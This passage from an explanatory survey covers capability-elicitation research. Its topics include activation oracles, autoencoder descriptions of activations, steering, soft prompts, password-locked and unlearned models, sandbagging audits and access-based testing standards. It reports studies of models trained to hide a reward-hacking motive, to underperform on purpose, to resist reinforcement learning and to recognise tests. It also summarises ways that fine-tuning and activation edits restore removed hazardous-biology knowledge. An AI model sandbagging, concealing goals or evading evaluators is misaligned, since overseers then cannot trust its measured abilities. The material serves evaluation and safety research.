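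The secret-word game is also a fairly easy case, because a model that gives hints is using the secret while the oracle reads its activations. Suppressed knowledge may never reach the activations. Training an oracle specifically on models with secrets isn't a safe remedy, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained this way can develop blind spots for the concepts it is supposed to detect.

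Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need to ask the right question. They start with two copies of the model under examination. One learns to write a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

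$$\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted secret motive. The model had been trained on made-up documents about a nonexistent research paper, which described flaws in the system that scores its answers. Further training had taught it to exploit the flaws and conceal this. An automatic investigator with access to the descriptions the method produced could identify the motive without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Some of the descriptions named the nonexistent paper.

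The describing model began as a copy of the examined one, so its weights already contained the invented study. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. This matters little for testing whether the examined model's weights contain the knowledge, because the describing model started with the same weights, but it matters more for finding out what the examined model was using when it gave a particular answer.

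Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. In the test with the secret motive, a version of the tool trained on a later layer didn't mention the scoring system at all. The descriptions can help suggest what to test next, but leaving something out isn't good evidence that the model lacks it.

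The tool's descriptions may also help detect sandbagging, which requires a model to recognise that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never said so in its answers. The tool flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In one evaluation, however, it missed cases where the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

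### Steering and removing a direction

Steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activations while the model runs, at a strength $\alpha$ that the tester chooses:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A common way to find $v$ is to subtract the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for another. To remove a direction instead, the tester takes a vector $u$ of length 1 and subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

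$$h \rightarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

The later layers then run as usual. If the missing ability appears, that is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model itself has used the information to produce an answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to check one of their descriptions of an activation. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a hidden instruction that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two, which made it give odd numbers more often. Steering with a random vector had less effect. This control matters because any strong steering can change what a model does.

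Dang and colleagues used the removal of a direction to recover suppressed knowledge. Their treatment trains the model so that, for text from the forget set,

$$h_{\text{treated}} \approx h_{\text{original}} + c\,u,$$

where $u$ is a fixed direction and $c$ a large number. If the training works as intended, the original activation is still there under a large constant. Dang and colleagues estimated the direction by averaging the difference between the treated and original models' activations, and then removed it. For the model treated with a random $u$, the hazardous-biology score rose from 26.8% to 62.8%, just short of the original 63.9%.

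The direction has enough entries to hold an answer key, but it is very unlikely to have supplied the answers. When Dang and colleagues estimated the direction from cybersecurity data, removing it restored the biology score to 63.0%. Cybersecurity data can't contain the answers to a thousand biology questions, so the knowledge must have been in the treated model's weights. A general improvement in test-taking can't explain the result either, because the score on the broad MMLU exam rose by less than two points.

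Other tests of the same model were less sensitive. A searched prefix brought the biology score to only 30.1%. Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set brought it to 59.0%, but the same fine-tuning failed on a second model, for which $u$ was a direction associated with truthful answers. That model's score fell from 29.7% to 25.3% after fine-tuning, while removing the direction restored it to 62.8%. A tester who relied on the logit lens, a searched prefix and a little fine-tuning could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

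In these experiments, altering the activations predicted what the model could recover, but reading them didn't. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be "superficial masking" rather than true erasure. Their test requires both the original model and the treated one. A developer has both, but an outsider may have only the released version and would need another way to find the direction.

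They were mainly interested in the treatment's side effects. They measured truthfulness, sentiment, refusal, bias, language and the ability to follow instructions, and found that the choice of $u$ could change each of them. A direction associated with refusal raised the share of harmless instructions that Llama-3-8B refused from 3.8% to 100%. With a direction associated with naming capitals, Zephyr-7B gave the right capital for 69.0% of countries without being asked, up from 24.6%. The original model had scored 91.5% when the prompt asked for the capital, so the direction mostly changed which of its existing abilities the model used.

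### Soft prompts that can produce anything

A soft token is a vector that takes the place of a token's embedding but need not match the embedding of any real token. To search for a soft prompt $s$, a program starts with random tokens and uses gradients to adjust their vectors until the target text $y$ becomes likely:

$$\max_s \; \log P_\theta\big(y \mid E(x), s\big),$$

where $E(x)$ stands for the embeddings of the ordinary prompt. A tester can run a similar search at a later layer by looking for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes $y$ likely when added to the activations. Either search needs the weights and, in this form, the exact text that the model is supposed to have forgotten.

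Earlier researchers used soft prompts to extract supposedly unlearned text and took their success as a sign that unlearning had failed. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same search would also succeed on a model that had never learned the text.

They used the invented authors of the TOFU benchmark and two chat models, Llama-2 with seven billion weights and Llama-3 with eight billion. For each, they compared the original model, a version fine-tuned on TOFU, and versions treated with seven unlearning methods. The search started with few soft tokens and doubled the number, up to 16, whenever 3,000 steps of optimisation weren't enough to produce the target answer. The average number of soft tokens it needed was almost the same everywhere:

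| Model | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, not trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The result for the original Llama-2 is decisive, because that model came out before TOFU and can't have been trained on TOFU's fictitious authors. The search still found the "forgotten" answers about as easily as it did in a model trained on them. With 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

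Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with facts about Harry Potter. A published version of Llama-2 that had been trained to unlearn the subject needed between 4.1 and 6.5 soft tokens on average, depending on the prompt format, and an ordinary Llama-3 needed 5.6. This comparison is less useful because it doesn't include a model that had never read about Harry Potter.

Chen and colleagues then searched for soft prompts that would produce random strings of letters, digits and symbols, which no model could have learned. A single soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. Some searches failed and had to start again, but no string needed more than ten restarts. They did not try longer strings because they ran out of computing power, so the limit may be higher.

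Counting bits helps explain these results. Each character came from a set of 94, so a 150-character string contains $150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983$ bits. An ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits, so a text prompt would need at least 66 tokens to specify the string. A soft token in these models has 4,096 adjustable numbers, so it needs to store only about a quarter of a bit in each. The model then has to do little more than decode the string.

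A successful search of this kind is almost no evidence that the model still has the knowledge, because the search succeeds almost every time whether or not the model has it. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against using such results to declare an unlearning method ineffective. Their results also do not show that the seven methods worked, and they note that simpler tests have already broken most of them.

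They also checked whether the soft tokens themselves differed. A classifier could distinguish those found for the original models from those found for the fine-tuned ones, but it couldn't reliably classify those found for the unlearned models.

### Limits that would restore the value of a latent search

The search failed as a test because it used the answer to every question and could store that answer in a new vector each time. The most useful restriction is to find one vector using a few questions, then score the model on many others whose answers can't be inferred from the first few. This is why it is convincing when removing a single direction restores a thousand biology answers.

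Testers can also limit the size of the change, for example by allowing only perturbations with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ or by keeping each soft token close to the embedding of a real one. Like a short text prompt, a smaller change has less room to encode the answer itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that searches restricted to real tokens may suit auditing better because they are weaker, but doubt that such searches could extract whole passages.

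Nobody can tell in advance the right value of $\varepsilon$. A tester could set it by running the search on a reference model, or for invented facts of the same kind, and lowering the limit until the search stops succeeding. At that limit, the search should still succeed on a positive control whose knowledge is suppressed but intact. If no limit meets both conditions, the search can't distinguish hidden knowledge from text that the search itself put in.

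## The methods tested against each other

When prompting, fine-tuning or a search of a model's activations doesn't reveal an ability, the model may lack it or the method may have missed it. Researchers can remove this doubt by building a model with a planted capability, an ability they deliberately hide and can switch back on. Because they know the ability is there, they can count any failure to find it as a miss. They can then compare methods by counting each one's misses on the same set of these models, which serve as positive controls.

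### Models that need a password

Most of this work uses a design from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a certain password and imitates a much weaker model when it doesn't. The tester tries to recover the good performance without using the password. Success is measured by the recovery share from the unlearning experiments, with the locked model's score under the password replacing the original model's score. Because the password score comes from the locked model itself, it shows that the ability survived the locking.

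Greenblatt and colleagues locked open models with about seven billion weights on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. For the first three, the locked models imitated Pythia-1B, which has only one billion weights. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, which for code and mathematics came from GPT-4.

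On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is one letter, took a few hundred. A long solution shows the model much more about what the tester wants than a letter does, and a letter is easier to memorise. Fine-tuning on one group of problems usually recovered performance on the others too, even when each group had its own password.

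### When good demonstrations are missing

The results were worse when the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The locked models did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they did with the password, however many examples they trained on. Even correct demonstrations didn't fully restore performance at explaining mistakes in code, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate their style well. Performance returned almost fully when Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on answers from the strong model they had used to create the lock.

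A low score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the quality of the demonstrations more than the model's limits. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this concern to Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem will get harder as models surpass the people who could write demonstrations for them.

A tester who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can still use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden performance on both coding tasks. It worked less well on mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it rarely produces a right answer to reward. In one of the methods, the model wrote 640 solutions per round. If one in a thousand were right, more than half of the rounds would contain no right solution.

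Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that researchers can train models to resist reinforcement learning meant to draw out their abilities, although fine-tuning on example answers quickly recovered the suppressed abilities. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that unreliable supervision can be enough to stop a model underperforming on purpose if testers combine fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. According to a summary from MATS, a research programme for people entering AI safety, this depends on the model not being able to tell training from deployment. Otherwise it can perform well during training and underperform again afterwards.

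### Whether steering works

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models with planted capabilities. Some of the models had an extra defence called circuit breaking, which reroutes the activations when the password that unlocks the capability is absent. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, while steering failed, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). On code generation, the hardest case, only fine-tuning recovered the capability. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

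Le and colleagues suspected that the steering had failed because it added a vector of fixed strength. They instead set the activation's position along a direction to a chosen value:

$$h \rightarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v.$$

Here $v$ is a direction of length 1 that separates the model's activations when it performs well from those when it underperforms, and $t$ is the activations' typical position along $v$ when the model performs well. With $t = 0$, the formula removes the activations' component along $v$.

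Steering along a direction in the models' activations recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered about as much, 90% to 103%. Removing the direction was far less reliable, recovering from 6% to 101%. Detailed tests on one small model suggest why. Its accuracy stayed low until the activation had moved about 60% of the way from the locked position to the unlocked one, and then rose steeply. A tester who moved it only half as far as needed would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that steering doesn't work. Steering also recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, and 44% in a third.

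These tests gave steering an advantage that a real auditor wouldn't have, because Le and colleagues found the steering direction by comparing activations with and without the password. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes a way to steer without it, using correct answers to 40 questions and the locked model's own activations. On easy science questions, this method raised the average accuracy of six locked models from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning and 92% for the models without their locks. If this result holds more widely, steering needs no more outside information than fine-tuning does.

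In one of Le and colleagues' experiments, neither steering nor fine-tuning recovered much of the ability that circuit breaking had hidden. With the password, the circuit-broken models scored within four points of normal. Without it, steering made them slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance. A prompt could therefore still bring out the ability, but a tester relying on fine-tuning would have missed most of it.

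When Le and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters, steering seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance of a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*. But much of the text the model wrote was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when only coherent answers were counted. Like searched prefixes, steering restored the right letters but not the ability to write useful answers.

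### No method always comes first

Fine-tuning can also work less well than a simple prompt. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried several methods on four versions of Mistral built to the designs in *The Elicitation Game*. The first two columns of results below are for prompting alone, with either five solved examples or the opening words of the answer supplied. The last two are for fine-tuning either a small adapter or all the weights, averaged over five runs.

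| Model | Solved examples | Supplied opening | Adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 57.0% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked, chat | 51.4% | 50.3% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 60.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, chat | 28.1% | 25.4% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

Fine-tuning the password-locked models brought out only about half of the accuracy that five solved examples did, probably because the fine-tuning was weak. Niyigaba and colleagues used just four demonstrations in their main experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. With more data or better settings, fine-tuning might well have worked best.

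The ranking of the methods also changed from model to model when Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to underperform on MMLU. Five solved examples lowered the score of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights from 24.3% to 15.6%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 68.1%. On Qwen3-32B, five examples gave 73.0% and fine-tuning averaged 63.6%. The fine-tuning scores had a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs, so a single run could have given a very misleading result.

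The most dependable method in this study used evidence from inside the model to choose which parts to fine-tune. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between tokens) whose activity became less connected to that of related heads when the model underperformed, then trained adjustments to only those heads. The two password-locked models scored 52.3% and 51.6% with this method, well above their scores with ordinary fine-tuning, and the results varied less between runs.

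### Audits without knowing the answer

Researchers who know which models hide something can keep adjusting a method until it works. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its partners tried to prevent this with an auditing game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A second team had to find those two without knowing how the first had made them.

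The auditors learned little from transcripts and prompts. Some prompts raised the scores of ordinary models as much as those of models with a hidden ability, and the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. Probes that read the activations for signs of deception pointed to one of the two models with a hidden ability, but they also gave false alarms on harmless quirks of style, so the auditors didn't rely on them.

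Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task recovered the full hidden ability in both models. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of it. The auditors found one of the two models with a single demonstration but ran out of time to try this on the other, where it worked after the game ended. They classified two of the five models correctly in the game. Demonstrations of other tasks helped with the model that underperformed broadly but not with the one that hid a single skill, so a tester worried about hacking should train the model on hacking tasks.

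Two successes in two attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, by the same 95% standard that gives the rule of three. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how reliable the methods are.

The same training sometimes helped models that weren't hiding anything, including one that gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Such a gain is a false alarm for an auditor looking for deliberate underperformance, but it may reveal an ability that ordinary prompts had missed. The demonstration may also have taught the model something, as it clearly did in tic-tac-toe. Most models became nearly perfect at the game because the opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

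The score with the password isn't a firm upper limit on the model's ability either. In the model that hid only its skill at hacking exercises, the password raised the score by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. Without a reference model trained on the same demonstration, we can't tell whether the extra gain came from something the demonstration taught or from an existing ability that the password didn't bring out.

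### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

The broadest comparison of methods uses unlearned models, which have no password. Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology, saving eight versions along the way for each method. With one published model, this made 65. They attacked all of them in eleven ways:

- Five attacks changed only the prompt. Two used gradients, one searched for natural-looking text, one had another model write the prompts, and one used a prompt written by hand.
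- Six attacks tampered with the model. They altered its input embeddings or the activations at one layer, deleted the least important 15% of its weights, or fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text or biology papers. For the biology papers, Che and colleagues trained either an adapter or all the weights.

Each attack had to find one change that worked for every question, so it couldn't store a separate answer for each.

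Che and colleagues gave each treated model $M'$ a score that penalises general damage:

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W_{\text{chance}}}.$$

$W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, and $M$ is the original model. A model that falls to chance on hazardous biology and loses nothing else scores 1. Circuit breaking, used here as an unlearning method, lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, which gives $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$. For each method, this table shows the version with the highest score:

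| Unlearning method | Biology score before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
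| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Tampering restored most of the lost accuracy for every method except TAR, whose model could barely hold a conversation. Fine-tuning was especially effective. Che and colleagues report that it could undo unlearning within 16 steps, although they also list runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the hazardous-biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. As in the earlier experiment with ten texts, most of the knowledge must already have been in the models.

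The circuit-breaking result also makes Le and colleagues' failure to fine-tune their circuit-broken models weaker evidence that those models can't be fine-tuned. The models and training data differed, but circuit breaking doesn't always stop fine-tuning, and better settings might have worked on their models too.

Che and colleagues then asked whether the attacks succeed on the same models. They tabulated the gain in biology score that each of 11 attacks produced on each of 65 models. Using principal component analysis, which approximates a table by combining a few patterns, they found that three patterns explained 89% of the variation. Three patterns would explain far less if the attacks had nothing in common, so much of what makes a model resist one attack must also help it resist others.

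On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 of the models, it also did at least as well as a private prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had developed. Most of the researchers had no access to that attack, so they couldn't have adjusted their methods to it.

However, the 65 models aren't independent tests, because all come from one base model and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. If results within a run had a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction would reduce the effective sample size from 65 to about 14. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with other base models and subjects before relying on a figure like 64 out of 65.

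### From fine-tuning to prompts

For models that people can use only by sending prompts, it matters whether a prompt could recover the same abilities as fine-tuning. Che and colleagues propose fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompt attacks might achieve. For all but one of the models, the score $F$ after fine-tuning was at least as high as the score with the best prompt found. But a search gives only a lower bound on what prompts can achieve, so the best possible prompt might do better or worse than fine-tuning.

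The experiments support treating a low score after fine-tuning ($F$) as evidence that prompts will fail too, because prompts rarely beat fine-tuning. The exceptions include one model in the main comparison and five in the comparison with the private attack. The original Llama model scored 75% with the best prompt and 71% with the best tampering. The password-locked Mistral models are clearer exceptions, because a prompt with five solved examples beat fine-tuning by a wide margin. A low $F$ is therefore reassuring only if the fine-tuning was strong and the tester also tried good prompts.

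A high $F$ is much weaker evidence that a prompt would work. For GradDiff, RepNoise, circuit breaking and PB&J, tampering raised the score by 33 to 42 points, while the best prompts raised it by only one or two. The best prompt raised the score by five points even on the original model, before any unlearning, so gains that small aren't evidence of leftover knowledge. Only the two versions of RMU and ELM gained more than five points from prompts.

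The correlations don't support the inference either. The five prompt attacks tended to succeed on the same models, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, but their correlations with the tampering attacks were generally weaker and more varied. Milder tampering, such as deleting unimportant weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia, best predicted whether prompt attacks would succeed. Fine-tuning on biology papers recovered more than these did but predicted prompt success less well. For the private attack, only deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still predicted success well.

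Tampering results improved forecasts of the worst prompt attack. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict it, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83, so the variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%. The forecasts didn't carry over well to a different test of dangerous biology, where most tampering results were only weakly related to performance once the researchers had adjusted for ordinary WMDP scores.

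There may be effective prompts that nobody found. The best prompt attack brought the RMU model to only 34% here, but Łucki and colleagues had got much further with another RMU model by adapting their search to RMU. So some of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning comes from weak searches. The soft-token experiments don't show how much, because the right input vectors can make a model produce almost any text, even text it never learned.

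Fine-tuning can recover a behaviour that no prompt can. If somebody alters a model's last layer so that it always gives the word "no" an overwhelmingly high score, no prompt will get anything else out of it, but a little fine-tuning can lower that score and bring back everything the model knew. Real treatments are subtler. The closest case is probably the model in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that fine-tuning restored after prompts had failed, although training on the forget set may have retaught it some of the texts.

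Password-locked models can't show how often fine-tuning reveals an ability that no prompt could, because they are designed so that a known prompt reveals the hidden ability. Experiments with planted capabilities therefore measure how often fine-tuning misses an ability that a prompt could reveal. Unlearned models come with no guarantee that such a prompt exists. To answer the original question, researchers would need models that are known to resist all prompts, and nobody has a way to establish that for a realistic model.

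### Planted abilities and natural ones

How well these results apply to other models depends on whether planted abilities resemble those that become hidden by accident or through a model's own strategy. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that their models may contain little more than a simple switch triggered by the password, while a naturally hidden ability might depend on context in much more complicated ways. They also trained the strong model specifically on each task before locking it, so the hidden behaviour may be easier to elicit than an ability that a model picked up during general training and has never used.

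One experiment tested whether fine-tuning can unlock a model only when the password lock is a thin layer added at the end of training. It used very small networks, with 18 million weights, that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Some networks learned all the functions before receiving the lock, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still fairly few. Fine-tuning therefore also worked on locks that were present from the start, at least in networks this small.

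Le and colleagues made models underperform through instructions, password training or reinforcement learning. The directions that separated good from poor performance were nearly unrelated across the three methods, and a direction from models following instructions recovered about 0% of the hidden performance in password-locked ones. But a direction found with school science questions also restored answers about hazardous biology when the researchers had hidden both abilities in the same way. A positive control can therefore cover a different subject from the one that worries the tester, but it should hide its ability by the same means. In a natural case, the tester may not know what those means are.

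A model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals might also adapt to the test. Taylor and colleagues warn that its hidden capabilities could be harder to elicit than those of a password-locked model. But it could also be easier to catch if it has to reason in writing about when and how to underperform, because testers could read that reasoning. Their own models didn't need to reason about it because training had made underperforming automatic.

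Direct evidence is scarce because researchers know of only a few natural cases. Greenblatt and colleagues mention one, in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. The ordinary models that improved after one demonstration in the auditing game may be further cases. But testers learn of such cases only when some method succeeds, so they can't count the abilities that every method missed. Miss rates are therefore probably lower for planted abilities than for natural ones, but nobody knows by how much.

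## Matching the standard of proof to the threat and the access

Evaluators cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can know how many abilities every method misses. A more useful aim is to try harder to elicit the behaviour than the people who might misuse the model will. The effort this takes depends on who those people are and what they can change, so a test that finds nothing may be good enough evidence for a chatbot but very weak evidence for a model that anyone can download.

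### Standing in for the adversary

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer's essay for Redwood Research, treats elicitation as a way to set an upper limit on how well a model will perform a dangerous task after release. The limit is wrong if a human adversary gets more out of the model than the testers did, perhaps with better scaffolding or further training. Clymer calls testing for this possibility "human-bounding elicitation". The limit is also wrong if something in real use triggers behaviour that the test inputs did not. Testing for that is "generalization-bounding elicitation". Both kinds use prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning, so it is easy to do one and assume that it covers the other.

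The developer tests with a substitute at least as dangerous as whatever it doesn't trust. For human adversaries, the substitute is a red team, a group that plays the attacker. Clymer imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists trying to misuse the model. In three months, 100 people put in about 50,000 hours. Twenty lone attackers would each need more than a year of full-time work to match that, so if the red team fails, the attackers will probably fail too.

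The argument is weaker against a government that has its own methods, or against the combined efforts of everyone who experiments with a public model. Clymer concedes that the red team is less competent than the whole open-source community, but notes that lone attackers mostly depend on what that community publishes, which the red team can also read.

Test results go out of date as researchers invent new methods, and no red team can anticipate them all. Clymer therefore suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short, fixed ones. The developer tests under conditions somewhat worse than today's, then repeats the test as fine-tuning and scaffolding improve. This works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still restrict it after a bad result.

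### When the model is the adversary

For generalization-bounding, the developer replaces the model with a version that should do its best. One option is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. That training would expose and remove a general reluctance to do harm, but it might never reveal underperformance limited to a few important tasks. The other option is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, which helps only if the model also underperforms on the training examples.

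Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, picks five at random for training and tests on the rest. If the model underperforms on just one task, that task has an even chance of being in the test half, where training never corrects it directly. Taylor and colleagues ran into the same problem in their auditing game. Clymer thinks the model also has trouble choosing how many tasks to underperform on. If it chooses only a few, the low scores may stand out against its other results, and if it chooses many, developers who are trying to improve it will probably train it to stop underperforming.

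Clymer thought that the models of the time were not capable of such targeted underperformance, so prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. That is harder to assume now that a model such as GPT-5.2 recognises nearly all traditional evaluations as tests. A model has to recognise a test to underperform on it in this way, though it can recognise a test without underperforming.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that how thorough elicitation must be depends on which of these threats the evaluator is considering. For misuse, evaluators can have an unfair advantage because they can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored interface. For a model that might cause harm by itself, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart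 know of no way to justify claiming that they have. The standards below therefore apply to misuse. Limiting what users can change gives much less protection against a model that acts on its own.

### A standard for each kind of access

| Access | What an adversary can change | What proves presence | What clean result is enough | Effort due | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The wording of messages | A harmful answer that the tester can reproduce | Skilled searchers fail, after succeeding on a positive control | More than all likely attackers together | When new jailbreaks appear, or the model or its filters change |
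| Programming interface | Wording, tools, settings and number of attempts | A success by the model with its tools | The same, with tools and retries, and scores that have stopped rising with the budget | At least the budget of the richest likely attacker | Also when better agent software appears |
| Fine-tuning service | The weights, within the provider's limits | Recovery after training on data that couldn't have taught the ability | No dangerous performance after any training the service allows | Many settings, with harmful and harmless data | When the service changes, and for risky customer models |
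| Private weights, open to theft | Everything, after a theft | Recovery with far less training than a reference model needs | Worst-case fine-tuning fails | The skill and budget of a capable thief | When training methods improve or security weakens |
| Public weights | Everything, permanently | The same as for stolen weights | Worst-case fine-tuning fails by a margin that covers later methods | The developer's best methods | Before release; later tests can only warn people |

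When attackers have chat access, the failure of ordinary prompts can't show that a model is unable to produce a behaviour, because attackers can search for a rare wording that works. Anyone who finds one can post it online, so evaluators have to search better than all the attackers combined, not just the best one. Evaluators can use the model's weights to guide their search, which gives them a large advantage. If they find nothing, they still need a positive control, which tests whether the same search method can find a behaviour the model is known to have.

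A programming interface lets people write software that sends thousands of prompts, gives the model tools and checks the results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how much this can matter by giving six models far more tokens per attempt than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised scores by 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, but the test used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two more solved. Scores rose by at most 1.3 points on two software benchmarks, where the usual budgets were already large, and by almost nothing on a medical one.

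A small token budget would mislead evaluators most when they test hacking. All ten models tested on 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of performance against tokens used, because its high end is relevant to well-funded attackers and its low end to people with little money.

Retries help more when the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may not discover a mistake for weeks. Evaluators should therefore let models retry hacking tasks with feedback, even if they don't do so for biology.

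A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without downloading them. Che and colleagues cite work in which ten examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. The provider can refuse dangerous training data, but harmless data also brought back suppressed knowledge in the recovery experiments. Tests of the service should therefore include the kind of harmless data that customers send every day. The provider can also test a customer's finished model before making it available, a safeguard that's impossible with downloaded weights.

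Someone who steals private weights can do everything that a user of public weights can. There will be far fewer such people, but a group able to rob a leading developer is likely to have other skills too. The appropriate test is worst-case fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model to be as dangerous as they can. The developer can respond to a dangerous result by improving security, and can still offer the model to ordinary users. If the evaluators fail to make the model dangerous, that is good evidence that a thief would fail too.

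### Choosing a margin

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes attackers by their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can use. An evaluator can turn this into a rough calculation. Suppose a developer expects attackers to make $N_u$ attempts before the next test, and the evaluators make $N_e$ attempts without a success. Suppose also that one attempt by an evaluator is worth $s$ attempts by an attacker. By the rule of three, the evaluators can be 95% confident that their own success rate is at most $3/N_e$. The number of successes to expect from the attackers is then at most

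$$\frac{3N_u}{sN_e}.$$

Evaluators can get the value of $s$ from a positive control. If they succeed on it once in 50 attempts, and people recruited to resemble the attackers succeed once in 500, then $s$ is 10. If both sides make 10,000 attempts, the evaluators have a tenfold advantage.

| Evaluators' advantage, $sN_e/N_u$ | Expected successes by attackers, at most | Chance of at least one, at most |
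|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3% |

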